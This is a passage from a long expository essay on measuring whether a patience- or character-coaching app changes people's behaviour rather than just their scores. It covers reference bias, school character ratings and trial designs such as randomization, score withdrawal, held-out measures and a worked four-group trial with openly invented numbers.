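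Lira and colleagues describe an older study of interview training that suggests a partial remedy. Participants rated their skills before the training. Afterwards, they rated their current skills and re-estimated their starting skills, this time giving lower ratings. Improvement measured from these later estimates agreed better with independent judges' ratings. The patience app could ask its users in June how patient they now think they were in January. But someone who has paid for six months of coaching may want to remember January as worse than it was, so this method could show improvement where there was none as easily as the usual one misses real improvement.

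Comparisons between groups are risky for the same reason. If the company sold its app to a hospice and a trading firm, nurses whose colleagues are patient might give themselves lower scores for patience than traders whose colleagues are not.

### Character on a report card

Some American schools began reporting on pupils' character before researchers had agreed on how to measure it. KIPP, a network of charter schools, is the best-known example. Some of its schools regularly give each pupil a "Character Growth Card", on which teachers rate strengths such as grit, gratitude and curiosity.

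A card like this can start a useful conversation between a teacher, a pupil and her parents, and it doesn't depend on how strictly the pupil judges herself. This is a particular advantage at KIPP. West and colleagues report that an evaluation of its middle schools found large gains in test scores and time spent on homework but no change in pupils' own ratings of their self-control and persistence. But a pupil who knows her teacher is rating her gratitude has a reason to say thank you more often when the teacher is listening, and teachers at a school that prides itself on character have a reason to see improvement.

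A group of California school districts known as CORE went further by planning to judge schools on such measures. In August 2013, the federal Department of Education let the districts set up their own accountability system. Test-based results would make up 60% of a school's rating. The rest would come from the school's climate and its pupils' social and emotional development, measured partly by asking the pupils. The districts had not chosen the social and emotional measures when they applied, but later settled on surveys of self-management, social awareness, self-efficacy and growth mindset (the belief that ability can improve with effort).

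In 2015, Angela Duckworth and David Yeager argued against using existing measures of this kind to hold schools accountable. Questionnaires suffer from faking and reference bias, and performance tasks have other problems, such as scores that improve with repetition. A measure can be good enough for research, or for helping a teacher improve a lesson, without being good enough to compare schools. Duckworth had more reason than most to defend the questionnaires, since she helped develop the grit scale. She also worked on the Boston study and the later study by Lira and colleagues.

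A system that rewarded self-rated self-control would have penalized the Boston charter schools, even though their pupils were learning more maths and missing fewer days. Their head teachers could have recovered the lost points by expecting less of pupils. Growth mindset might have been a safer measure, because West and colleagues found little sign of reference bias in it. It measures a belief about intelligence, so pupils don't have to compare their behaviour with a standard. But a teacher can quickly tell a class which belief to report.

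The CORE districts' surveys had little or no time as a high-stakes measure, so none of this had much chance to happen there. Congress replaced the law behind the accountability system in December 2015, and the districts' special arrangement lapsed in 2016. The districts kept the surveys but used them mainly to help schools improve. We therefore can't learn from CORE how pupils and teachers would have responded to years of pressure. A patience app could sensibly follow the districts' later approach, showing questionnaire results to its coaches and users without rewarding anyone for raising them.

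### Points for good deeds in Rongcheng

The Chinese city of Rongcheng scored adults' conduct in a local social credit pilot. Residents started with 1,000 points, gained points for deeds such as volunteering or giving to charity, and lost points for offences such as traffic violations. A high score brought benefits, including better loan terms.

Volunteers help people whatever their motives, so the city may have gained from the scheme even if nobody became kinder. But you can't tell from a resident's points whether she cares about the people she helps or wants a cheaper loan. Rongcheng is also a poor guide to what users of a voluntary app would do. Its residents, like the Haifa parents, hadn't asked for the scheme, and they could lose more than a subscription discount if their points fell.

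### Whether people want to be more moral

In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well what changes they would like to see. Both groups were less interested in changes to honesty, compassion and fairness than in changes to traits with less moral weight, such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. A company may therefore be wrong to assume that nearly everyone would welcome help with their character.

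The difference is clearer in people's top three priorities. *When deciding how to improve our personalities* (Reynolds, 2020) reports that 48% of participants in one sample included becoming less anxious, while only 9% included becoming more compassionate and 3% becoming more moral in general. Similarly, few people in the PEACH trial chose to become more agreeable.

In a follow-up, *What's In It for Me?*, Sun and Jonathan Berman looked for the reasons in four studies of people in the UK. Participants thought they were already highly moral and expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. They didn't think moral traits were harder to change. In a London Business School article with the same title, Berman adds that admitting to a moral failing can force people to re-evaluate their lives in a way that admitting to being disorganized doesn't.

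These findings make it hard to defend adding moral goals to a general-purpose chatbot on the grounds that users would have agreed if asked, because most would probably have asked for something else first. They don't mean that people object to moral improvement. Someone who would most like to be less anxious may also be glad to become kinder, and a person who signs up for a kindness coach has shown that she wants one.

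An opt-in product may also fail to reach the people who most need to change. Sun and Goodwin found that people generally wanted to improve more on traits where they rated themselves poorly, but this was less true of moral traits. A dishonest person may feel little need for an honesty coach, and may expect to lose by using one, since Sun told WashU, in *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, that people expected honesty to bring fewer benefits to themselves and to others. Fairness and compassion appealed to them more.

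Patience is easier to sell, because people do want to be less angry. Reynolds lists anger, along with anxiety and depression, among the traits participants most wanted to reduce. But someone who downloads an app to feel less angry wants help with an unpleasant emotion and may not want to become more forgiving.

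## Evaluation designs that separate growth from performance

A company can have a rising patience score and good questionnaire results without knowing whether any of its users have grown. To find out, it needs tests in which growth and a rival explanation would produce different results. The table lists eleven designs for such tests.

| Design | What the evaluators do | Explanation it rules out |
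|---|---|---|
| Randomized comparison product | Give people either the coach or a similar app, by chance | Calmer people chose the coach, or any friendly app would have helped |
| Separate randomization of the score | Give everyone coaching but show only half their scores | People are responding to the score, not the coaching |
| Withdrawal test | Remove the score or reward | Users are patient only while it lasts |
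| Delayed follow-up | Measure again months later | The change is a passing effect of novelty or mood |
| Transfer test | Use situations the app never covered | Users have learned only the exercises |
| Held-out measure | Use a measure that nobody gains by raising | The product or its users have learned to please the judge |
| Reports from people who know the user | Ask a brother or colleague | Users only describe themselves differently |
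| Sampled recordings | Record short pieces of daily life | Users and their friends misremember what happened |
| Honesty task with group totals | Let people lie without any risk of exposure | People are honest only for fear of being caught |
| Solomon four-group design | Skip the opening test for half the participants | The opening test caused the change |
| Demand cues | Tell people openly what result to expect | People are trying to please the researchers |

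### Assigning the product by chance

People who download a patience coach and keep using it differ from people who don't. They may have been calmer to begin with, or they may have downloaded it in an unusually bad month and would have recovered anyway. A company that compares users with non-users will count these differences as benefits of the app.

A trial at the University of Illinois shows how large this mistake can be. Jones, Molitor and Reif (*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, 2019) recruited 4,834 employees and randomly offered 3,300 of them a two-year wellness programme that included health screenings, a questionnaire about health habits, and activities such as classes. The other 1,534 couldn't join. About 56% of those offered the programme completed the first year's screening and questionnaire.

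The researchers estimated the programme's effects in two ways. First, they compared people who completed those steps with people who had the same offer but didn't complete them, as many earlier studies of wellness programmes had done. Second, they compared the two randomly assigned groups and scaled up the difference to allow for people who turned the offer down. The table shows the results for the first year.

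| Outcome | Participants against non-participants | The same, adjusted for earlier differences | Randomized comparison, also adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$52 |
| Campus gym visits per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| Ran in a local race | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Left the job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.3 points |
| Had ever had a health screening | +7.3 points | +6.1 points | +5.6 points |

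The rise in screening is the only randomized difference in the table that is distinguishable from zero. Participants were already healthier before the programme started, having spent $1,384 less on medical care over the previous year than non-participants. Adjusting for a long list of such differences removed only part of the false benefit, so even a company with rich data on its users can't rely on statistical adjustment instead of random assignment.

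The patience app's evaluators should compare everyone assigned to the coach with everyone assigned to the alternative, including people who quit in the first week, so that departures can't raise the average.

The Illinois comparison group got no programme, so the design controlled for self-selection but not for the effects of attention or of expecting to improve. A comparison product can control for those too. It might look like the patience coach and take ten minutes a day, but teach people to write more clearly. The company has to build this second app and keep some customers away from the real one for months. The comparison could also be a poor choice, because rereading an email for clarity might itself calm people down, and the trial would then understate the coach's effect. A third group with no app would help show whether that had happened.

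Random assignment also works less well if the groups influence each other. In Illinois, only 3% of the comparison group said they had talked about the programme with coworkers, compared with 44% of those offered it. Patience probably spreads more easily, since a man whose wife stops shouting may shout less himself. Evaluators can avoid this by assigning whole households or offices, as Song and Baicker did with worksites in a similar wellness trial, but they then need many more people.

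Even a well-run randomized trial can mislead if people report their own results. According to *Illinois Workplace Wellness*, a results page from the National Bureau of Economic Research, clinicians found no significant change in employees' physical health after one or two years of a workplace wellness programme. Yet the programme slightly lowered employees' own estimates of their chances of having problems such as high cholesterol, by 0.07 standard deviations overall.

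### Separating the coaching from the score

If people with the full app do better than the comparison group, they may have learned from the coach or they may be trying to earn points. Evaluators can distinguish these explanations by randomizing the coaching and the score independently, which produces four groups.

| | No coaching | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | Comparison app | Coach alone |
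| Score shown | Score alone | Coach and score |

The judge scores every draft, but only half of the users see their scores. Suppose users who have the coach and see their scores write the highest-scoring drafts, but their colleagues find them no more patient than users who have only the coach. Showing scores has then produced performance, and the company could stop showing them without losing anything colleagues notice. If colleagues instead find them less patient than the coach-only users, showing scores is probably doing harm, perhaps by crowding out the motives users already had.

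Evaluators can vary rewards in the same way. The Illinois wellness programme randomly assigned employees rewards ranging from $50 to $650 for completing it. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois* notes that all six treatment groups had access to the same activities, so the researchers could see that increasing the reward had diminishing returns for participation. The patience app could vary the discount that each point earns and check whether colleagues' ratings rise along with the scores.

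An app that already runs A/B tests can run this four-group design with little extra work, though it needs more users than a two-group test. The main difficulty is keeping the score hidden. A coach that replies "Much warmer than yesterday!" is grading the user, and users can perform for praise as easily as for points. In the groups without a visible score, the coach should ask questions and avoid evaluating the user.

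### Taking the score away

In a withdrawal test, some randomly chosen users should keep their scores over the same weeks. Otherwise, the effects of a stressful December could be mistaken for a loss of patience caused by removing the scores. The judge can keep grading the other users' drafts without showing them the results, if they have agreed to that. But some users will stop writing drafts once they no longer see scores, so the evaluators also need a measure that doesn't depend on the app.

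The timing of the score's removal matters, since experiments that ended payments, fines and energy reports had results ranging from lasting habits to worse behavior than before. Evaluators can remove the score from different groups after one, three and six months. If patience drops sharply in the first group and hardly at all in the last, users probably needed the score for a while and then no longer did. Evaluators should also measure more than once after each removal, because users may be annoyed for a week or two about losing their points.

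Removing the coach tests whether users depend on its help, which removing the points alone can't show. A user who stays calm without points but still pastes every difficult email into the app no longer needs the reward but still needs the app. If a company removes both at once and her behavior gets worse, it won't know which removal caused the change.

A good result may not reflect growth. The user may be relying on a delay in her email program or still scoring herself in her head. A poor result isn't conclusive either, because a beginner who slips when the points stop might have kept the habit if she had practiced for another three months first.

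### Measuring again months later

A delayed follow-up can rule out effects that fade on their own, such as the appeal of a new app or the good mood after a friendly session. Anderson and colleagues suggest combining established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with outcomes specific to the behaviour in question. In a patience trial, the behaviour-specific outcomes would be more useful, since a person can become more satisfied with life without becoming more patient with others.

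The main drawback is that some people stop responding. Response rates to the Illinois survey after two years differed slightly between the groups, and Jones and colleagues suggest giving those answers less weight than insurance and employment records, which don't depend on anyone's reply. No such records exist for patience, but evaluators can pay people to answer even if they quit the app long ago. They can also calculate what the result would be if every missing person in the coached group had failed to improve. If the benefit still appears under that assumption, missing answers are unlikely to explain it.

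The comparison group also has to go without the coach until the follow-up is over. In Illinois, the researchers offered health screenings to the comparison group after one and two years, which could have hidden a small part of any later effect. A company will be tempted to give everyone the coach as soon as the early results look good.

### Situations the app never taught

A user who has answered 200 annoying messages in the app may have learned only how to answer annoying messages. Evaluators can check whether she has learned more by testing her in situations increasingly unlike the exercises. They might start with a rude message from a type of sender the app never used, then try a phone call with a confused customer, and finally make her wait 20 minutes for an appointment with no explanation. Stock phrases would help her answer the rude message but not get through the wait.

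Some of the situations should call for firmness, like the letter to the landlord, to test whether the app has only taught people to give way. Someone who hasn't seen the app's rubric should decide in advance what a good response would be.

These tests are expensive because they need actors, rooms and time. Participants may also guess that the slow receptionist is part of the study, particularly if they know the study is about patience. A failure to transfer doesn't prove that users were performing, because virtue can grow unevenly. A woman may have become sincerely patient with her sister but still be impatient in queues. The company could then claim that its app improves how people treat their families, as long as it had tested that separately.

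### Keeping a measure out of the target

Every design so far needs a measure other than the target score. Suppose the company optimizes the judge's score and sets colleagues' ratings aside as a check. Then a manager releases version 7 of the coach because it has the best ratings from colleagues. The company has now used the ratings to choose the product, so they are no longer a held-out measure.

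Part of the problem is luck, since the best of 20 noisy results usually looks better than it is. Testing version 7 on new users with new colleagues would correct for that luck.

Testing a version on new users won't help if it raises ratings without improving the users' character. Version 7, for example, may have won because it reminds users to bring in cakes during the week of the survey. Cake will raise the new users' ratings too, so a second test will seem to confirm the improvement. Only a different measure, such as ratings from family members who got no cake, would reveal the problem. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the coach having access to the ratings. If the company keeps choosing the versions that colleagues rate highly, it will end up with a product suited to getting high ratings from colleagues.

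Rejecting versions with poor ratings is also a form of selection, but a single rejection does much less damage than picking the best of 20 versions.

The simplest protection is to reserve one measure. An outside group collects it, keeps the results sealed until the company has committed to a version, and then publishes them whatever they are. Developers then know how their product did, so the next version needs a new reserved measure.

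A company that releases a new version every month may have to rotate measures instead. It could prepare several, such as ratings from colleagues, ratings from relatives and staged delays, and have the outside group draw one at random for each release. Once a measure has influenced a decision, the company treats it as part of the target and adds a new one to the pool, because a company that keeps reusing the same measures will gradually optimize for all of them. Old and new measures should overlap for a release or two so that the company can compare this year's results with last year's. Telling developers only whether a version passed, not by how much, also slows the leak of information about the measures.

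Providers who train on the delayed follow-ups that Anderson and colleagues propose can no longer use them as a held-out measure. Training on them could still be worthwhile if providers have another measure ready before they start. Anderson and colleagues also want providers to rerun the same tests after each major update. Repeating the tests makes changes between updates easy to see, but developers who know the tests can tune the product to them, so some tests should stay secret.

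### Asking people who know the user

A user's brother can notice things that she can't, and coaching doesn't change the standards he judges her by. His report can therefore rule out the possibility that only her description of herself has changed.

*This Examined Life*, a study of self-knowledge, shows one way to collect such reports. Eighty students each named a parent, their closest friend and, if possible, a romantic partner. The researchers emailed these people directly and told the students that they would never see the ratings. 182 people replied without being paid. A patience trial could also promise secrecy, which makes it easier for a brother to be frank. It could also ask each user for ten names and choose three at random, so that she can't pick only people who admire her.

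Friends and relatives who rate a user shouldn't know whether she has the coaching app or the comparison app, because they may see improvement if they hope for it. It also helps to ask them about particular acts, such as how many times she interrupted them this week, because "Is she patient?" invites an answer based on years of past behavior. In the trial of the personality-coaching app PEACH, friends confirmed only some of the changes that users reported, and without another measure it was hard to tell whose reports were accurate.

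### Recording pieces of daily life

Recordings can supply that other measure. *Eavesdropping on Character* (Bollich, Doris and colleagues, 2015) used the Electronically Activated Recorder, a small wearable device that switches itself on periodically. The 186 participants wore it for one or two weekends, and for most of them it recorded 50 seconds every nine minutes or 30 seconds every twelve. Three people listened to every recording in which the wearer spoke and noted whether it contained any of 14 behaviours, including apologizing, showing gratitude, criticizing and being condescending.

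People who behaved well on one occasion tended to do so on another. Differences in how well people behaved were about as stable as differences in how often they used words such as "the" or "of", so the recordings reflected something about the person and not just an unusual weekend.

Evaluators can use the recorder before and after a programme. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* draws on recordings of 208 healthy adults who wore it for a weekend before and after an eight-week meditation course. Recordings are especially needed when a programme teaches people to notice their own behaviour because, as *Dispositional mindfulness in daily life* explains, mindfulness may itself change how accurately people report what they do. *Ways of Knowing Compassion* reports that one study with the recorder found no relation between how mindful people said they were and how kindly they behaved.

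Coding recordings takes a lot of time. Bollich and colleagues coded 19,063 of them, and just playing those three times would take at least 470 hours. A language model could now do much of this work, but it shouldn't be the app's own judge, because users may have learned which phrases that judge scores highly.

The behaviours are also rare. Apologies appeared in only 1.6% of the recordings with speech, so 80 such recordings would contain about one. Researchers can use the recordings to compare large groups but can't fairly judge an individual user. The listeners agreed almost perfectly about apologies (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but poorly about sarcasm (0.39) and condescension (0.38). This is a problem for a patience trial because people who have learned not to shout may express their impatience through sarcasm. The recorder also misses silent acts that may show patience, such as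 deleting a furious email instead of sending it.

Recordings and acquaintances' reports can also give different results. Bollich (2016), in *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, compared recordings of 216 students with the students' own reports and those of 982 peers. Students and peers agreed moderately well with each other, but neither matched the recordings well. The peers may still be right, since a few days of audio is a small sample of someone they may have known for years. Evaluators should therefore decide beforehand which measure counts most, or they will be tempted to pick the one that favours the app.

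### Lies that show only in the totals

An honesty app has a harder problem, because people tend to lie when nobody can check. *Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013) describes a cheating experiment in which students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the first number. They earned one franc for reporting a one, two for a two, and so on up to five, but nothing for a six. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so nobody could later tell what the first roll had been.

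Researchers can't detect individual lies, but they can estimate from the totals how much lying there was. Honest people would report each number equally often. Nobody gains by falsely claiming a six, so people who report one are probably honest. Honest people roll a six one time in six, so the share of honest people is about six times the share who report a six. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39% of first-time participants were honest and about 20% lied as much as possible. Many others lied but claimed less than the maximum, perhaps to avoid looking like liars.

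An honesty app could give the task to both its users and a comparison group, then see which group claims less money. This rules out fear of exposure as the reason for honest reports, and it protects users because the company can't label any of them a liar. But the groups must be large. With the sixes method, a trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in honesty from 39% to 49%. Comparing the average amounts claimed should take fewer people.

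People who took part more than once were significantly less honest on later occasions. If the company tested the same users before and after six months of coaching, it might see honesty fall for reasons unrelated to the app. It should either use the task once, at the end, or have the comparison group repeat it too. Some people may also claim less to avoid seeming greedy rather than to be honest. And whether someone lies to a researcher for a few francs may not predict much about whether he tells his wife the truth about their savings.

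### When the first test changes people

Most trials begin by measuring everyone, but the measurement itself can change behavior. A man who answers 40 questions about his temper may start to watch it that evening. The questions may also prepare him for the coaching, so it works better in the trial than it would for ordinary customers, who never see the questions.

The Solomon four-group design can reveal both effects. Evaluators randomly assign people to four groups and measure everyone at the end.

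| Group | Opening test | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

The difference between B and D is the effect of the opening questionnaire alone. A − B is the effect of coaching on people who took the questionnaire, and C − D is its effect on people who didn't. If A − B is much larger than C − D, the app's benefit depends partly on the questionnaire, and customers who download the app without it should expect the smaller benefit, C − D.

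This design also needs many participants, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. The evaluators have no starting scores for half the participants, which makes it harder to see who improved. Because everyone takes the final test, the design can't show how people behave when nobody ever measures them. The design suits a company that plans to sell the app without the questionnaires it used in the trial.

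### Testing the wish to please

Users who like their coach may report progress to please it, or to please the researchers. It is hard to hide the purpose of the trial when the product is called a patience coach. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) suggest instead telling participants what result the researchers expect.

De Quidt and colleagues ran experiments with about 19,000 participants in all. Some participants read that the researchers expected them to do more of something than they normally would, such as work or give money away, and others read that the researchers expected less. If these hints affect participants more than their own guesses about what the researchers want, their behaviour without either influence must lie between the two groups' results. Across 11 tasks, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations.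 When participants read instead that they would be doing the researchers a favour, the gap rose to 0.6.

A trial of patience coaching could add a hint to its final questionnaire, telling some users in each group that the researchers expected more patience and others that they expected less. The smallest plausible benefit is the average score of coached users told "less" minus the average score of comparison users told "more". Swapping the hints gives the largest plausible benefit. If even the smallest is clearly above zero, users' wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the result.

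Adding the hints takes almost no extra work, since evaluators can repeat a few questions at the end of a survey instead of recruiting new people. The weaker hints would account for a quarter of the gain PEACH users reported in traits they wanted to increase, but the stronger ones could account for all of it. Evaluators should use both weaker and stronger hints, because three months with a friendly chatbot may create more loyalty than a few minutes with an anonymous researcher.

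The method assumes that most people go along with a hint, and on average they did. It doesn't cover people who want to see themselves as patient, because that wish doesn't depend on what the researchers expect.

### Secret tests and consent in advance

Measuring people covertly is the surest way to prevent performance, because nobody can perform for a test they don't know about, but it is surveillance. The company could send users insulting messages from invented strangers, or read the emails they write outside the app. This would expose users at their worst to a company that profits from them, and the company would be monitoring relatives and colleagues who never signed up. The insulting messages would also upset people, some of whom may have joined because they were already struggling.

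Advance consent is a partial answer. A user might agree at the start to up to five unannounced tests or recordings over the next six months. In the recorder studies, wearers similarly know about the device but not when it is on. Bollich and colleagues told participants that they would code a broad range of daily behaviour, without specifically mentioning moral behaviour. That description was honest but incomplete, and a company selling a patience coach would find it hard to be as vague.

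Sampling also limits the intrusion. In *Conversational Time Travel*, a study of everyday conversation, the device recorded 30 seconds at a time and captured only 2.5% of the day. A patience trial could also let users delete recordings before anyone heard them, have an outside group hold the data, and show the company only group averages. But deletion could bias the results, since people will probably delete the recordings in which they shouted.

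Consent only partly solves the problem of performance. Someone who knows that any phone call might be a test may behave well on all of them, then go back to snapping when the six months end. Evaluators could estimate this effect by asking the relatives of a second, randomly chosen group that never agreed to any sampling. People who accept a recorder may also differ from those who refuse, so the results may not apply to more private users.

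A user can't consent for her brother either. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* examines one response, a button that wearers put on to warn others that they may be recorded. The button is fairer to bystanders, but it may also remind the wearer to behave and make the brother more careful about what he says. Consent is weaker still if an employer provides the app, because workers may worry about how refusing looks. Call-centre staff should be able to use the coach without joining the trial, and their manager shouldn't learn who declined.

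### What none of the designs can observe

All these designs measure what people do or what someone says about it, and none directly measures their reasons, which Aristotle thought essential to virtue. A woman who stays calm with her brother in every test, with no score, recorder or reward, may care about him or may be hoping for a share of his house.

Asking a user why she acted helps a little, but she may not know, and after six months of hearing a coach talk about compassion, she has also learned which reasons sound good. Her brain activity or private diary would need interpretation too.

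Evaluators can still test particular reasons by removing what those reasons depend on. If she stays calm after the discount ends, she isn't doing it only for the discount. If she is also calm with people who can do nothing for her, an interest in her brother's house can't be the whole explanation. Each test she passes makes genuine concern more likely, but evaluators can't rule out a motive they didn't think to test. Failing a test doesn't show that concern was absent, because motives can be mixed. A man who becomes less patient when his points disappear may have cared about his son all along and still needed the points on bad days.

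A company should therefore describe its results in terms of conduct. It could truthfully say that, three months after the points stopped, relatives of people who used the coach reported fewer outbursts than relatives of people who used the other app. Saying that its users have become more virtuous would be a claim about their reasons, which the trial didn't test.

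## A worked trial of a patience-coaching app

A single trial of the patience app can combine several of these designs. This example is imaginary, and its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

An earlier study of a real patience app shows why the trial needs four groups. In *Mixed Results on the Efficacy of the CharacterMe Smartphone App*, Schnitker, Shubert and colleagues (2021) gave 618 teenagers in Los Angeles an app with short exercises, such as imagining how the other person felt during a quarrel. For two weeks the teenagers earned points for each exercise and watched a progress bar fill. On average, their ratings of their own patience didn't change. Even if the ratings had risen, the researchers couldn't have told whether the exercises or the points caused the rise, because everyone got both.

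### Four groups and three results

The company randomly assigns new users to one of four groups: coach and visible score (A), coach alone (B), visible score alone (C) or neither (D). People in C and D use the comparison app that teaches clear writing. The judge grades everyone's drafts, with their consent.

At week 8, acquaintances rate each user's patience without knowing which version of the app that user has. The company then hides the score from Groups A and C, keeps the coach for Groups A and B, and checks the judge's grades again four weeks later. It puts the acquaintances' ratings on the same scale as the judge's score, so that both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 in Group D.

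| Group | Judge's score, week 8 | Acquaintances' rating, week 8 | Judge's score after the score is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coach and visible score | 64 | 53 | 55 |
| B: coach alone | 54 | 53 | 54 |
| C: visible score alone | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| D: neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |

### Where the 14 points come from

A company that compared only A with D would announce a gain of 14 points. The other two groups make it possible to break that gain down:

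1. Showing the score without the coach adds 58 − 50 = 8 points.
2. Coaching without the score adds 54 − 50 = 4 points.
3. Together they add 14, which is 2 more than 8 + 4.

Statisticians call the extra 2 points an interaction because the effect of the coach depends on whether users also see the score. The coach's hints may help users work out what the judge scores highly, or the extra points could be due to chance.

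The acquaintances report a gain of only 3 points, all of it from coaching. They rate A and B the same, so they noticed no benefit from the visible score.

Group B's results suggest that acquaintances can notice gains in patience. The judge found a gain of 4 points in that group and acquaintances found 3, about three quarters as much. If the extra 10 points the judge gave Group A were equally real, acquaintances should have rated A 7 or 8 points higher than B. Most of A's lead therefore seems to come from users performing for the score.

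The results after the score is hidden support this reading. Group C loses all 8 of its points, and Group A loses 9 of its 14, which leaves it within a point of Group B. A stressful month can't explain the drop, because B and D stayed level over the same weeks. Coaching alone accounts for 4 of the 5 points Group A keeps. Users still have the coach, so nobody knows yet whether they could manage without it.

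Losing more than half of a gain in this way is realistic. In *Effect of Gamification With and Without Financial Incentives to Increase Physical Activity*, a trial with overweight veterans, a game with social support and money at stake added about 1,200 steps a day while it ran. After the game ended, the difference was 564 steps a day, which could have been due to chance.

### When impatient users leave

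So far everyone has stayed in the trial, but an average also rises when low scorers leave. Suppose 100 users average 50, and the 20 lowest scorers, who average 30, delete the app. The average rises to 55, because the remaining 80 users have 4,400 of the original 5,000 points. That 5-point rise equals the gain Group A had left after the company hid the score.

If the same kinds of people left all four groups, every average would rise by about the same amount and the comparisons would still be valid. The comparisons become misleading if a coach drives short-tempered users away by challenging them and the writing app doesn't.

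*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 trials of mental-health chatbots. In trials of up to eight weeks, about 18% of the people given a chatbot dropped out, close to the one-fifth in this example. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to drop out than people in the comparison groups, although in the shorter trials the difference could be due to chance. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials*, a review of workplace mental-health programmes, warns that analysing only the people who finish gives biased results when groups lose people at different rates.

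The company can check how much the missing users could change the result. Suppose Group A's final average of 55 comes from the 80% who stayed, while Group D lost nobody. If A's leavers would have averaged 30, the whole group's average is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50, and the gain disappears. If they would have averaged 50, the group's average is 54, and most of the gain remains. The company can also ask the leavers' acquaintances for ratings, provided the leavers agreed to this at the start.

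### How many users the trial needs

The company wants to be able to detect a 3-point effect of coaching on acquaintances' ratings, which is a fifth of a standard deviation. This target is fairly cautious, because in Stieger and colleagues' trial of the personality-coaching app PEACH, friends and relatives noticed increases equivalent to about 5 points on this scale.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a 5% two-sided test, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the formulas for four equal groups with N users in total:

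standard error of the main effect = 2 × 15 / √N

standard error of the interaction = 4 × 15 / √N

The main effect of coaching compares everyone who has the coach (A and B) with everyone who doesn't (C and D). Detecting a 3-point effect requires a standard error of at most 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07. For the main effect, that takes 784 users in total, or 196 per group. An interaction of the same size needs 3,136 users, or 784 per group.

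A simple trial of coaching against no coaching would also need 784 people. Testing the visible score as well requires no extra users, because each person counts in both comparisons. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* that a trial sized only for these two comparisons will be too small to detect interactions. With 196 users per group, the 2-point interaction in the judge's scores has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Detecting it reliably would take 1,764 users per group.

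Statisticians have long argued about this weakness. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), Neyman called interactions between two factors "practically undetectable", while Yates replied that only experiments of this type can assess them. The company can mostly avoid the problem because its primary questions are about main effects, namely whether acquaintances notice an effect of the coach and whether they notice an effect of the score.

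The company has to decide which comparison it cares about. On the judge's scale, coaching adds 4 points for users who can't see a score and 6 for users who can, and the pooled comparison gives the average, 5. If the company plans to sell the coach without a score, it needs to compare B with D. That comparison uses only half the users, so detecting a 3-point difference would take about 392 users per group. Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement*, advise against testing for an interaction first and then choosing the comparison, because this can bias the result.

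*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, a recent trial of an AI empathy coach, used the same layout, with short training videos in place of the score. A language model graded the messages of its 968 participants. Videos alone raised the overall grade by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach alone by 0.98, and both together by 1.26, less than the sum of the two separate effects. But the researchers found a statistically significant interaction for only one of the six habits they graded, giving unsolicited advice. With about 240 people per group, they could easily have missed others.

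The company must also recruit extra users to allow for dropouts. If 18% leave, it needs about 240 per group to finish with 196. Many more could drop out over a long follow-up. CharacterMe's researchers lost 42% of their teenagers by the one-month survey and 54% by six months, even though they paid participants. At the six-month rate, the company would need to start with about 430 per group.

### A result that would support habituation

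Suppose the judge's scores at week 8 are the same as before, but the later results look like this:

| Group | Judge's score, week 8 | Judge's score after the score is hidden | Acquaintances' rating at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coach and visible score | 64 | 62 | 59 |
| B: coach alone | 54 | 54 | 53 |
| C: visible score alone | 58 | 54 | 52 |
| D: neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Group A now keeps 12 of its 14 points. Acquaintances rate its users 9 points above group D and 6 points above group B, whose users had the same coach but never saw a score. Practising for a score seems to have made group A's users more patient than coaching alone would have. The habituation argument predicts this result when people start practising for a reward and continue without it.

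The company should still rule out the possibility that the raters reported a gain because they knew which version the user had. A user who can see her score can tell her brother about it, and he may then notice the patience he now expects. The company could ask raters whether the user ever mentioned a score, and check whether the gain also appears among those who say no.

### A result that would point to steering

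In another version of the trial, Group A gets the same 64 at week 8, but the rest of the table changes:

| Group | Judge's score, week 8 | Judge's score after the score is hidden | Acquaintances' rating at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coach and visible score | 64 | 63 | 50 |
| B: coach alone | 62 | 62 | 50 |
| C: visible score alone | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| D: neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Coaching raises the judge's score by 12 points even when users can't see the score, and showing it to them changes almost nothing, so few of them can be performing for points. But acquaintances notice no difference in the users, so a team that ran only a withdrawal test would be reassured too soon. The coach may be raising the score by writing users' sentences for them or giving them mild messages to answer.

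To find out, the company could send everyone the same infuriating message and have them answer it without the coach. If all four groups average 50, the coached users' replies were more patient only because the coach was helping. If the coached groups average 62, their users have learned to write patient replies but don't treat people they know any differently, and the company would need to change the exercises.

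It could also search the drafts for the coach's wording. In the empathy trial, people who had only the AI coach reused a full phrase it had recommended in 1.3% of conversations, though about a quarter contained a three-word fragment such as "it sounds like". If half the patience app's drafts contained whole lines from the coach, copying would largely explain the high scores.

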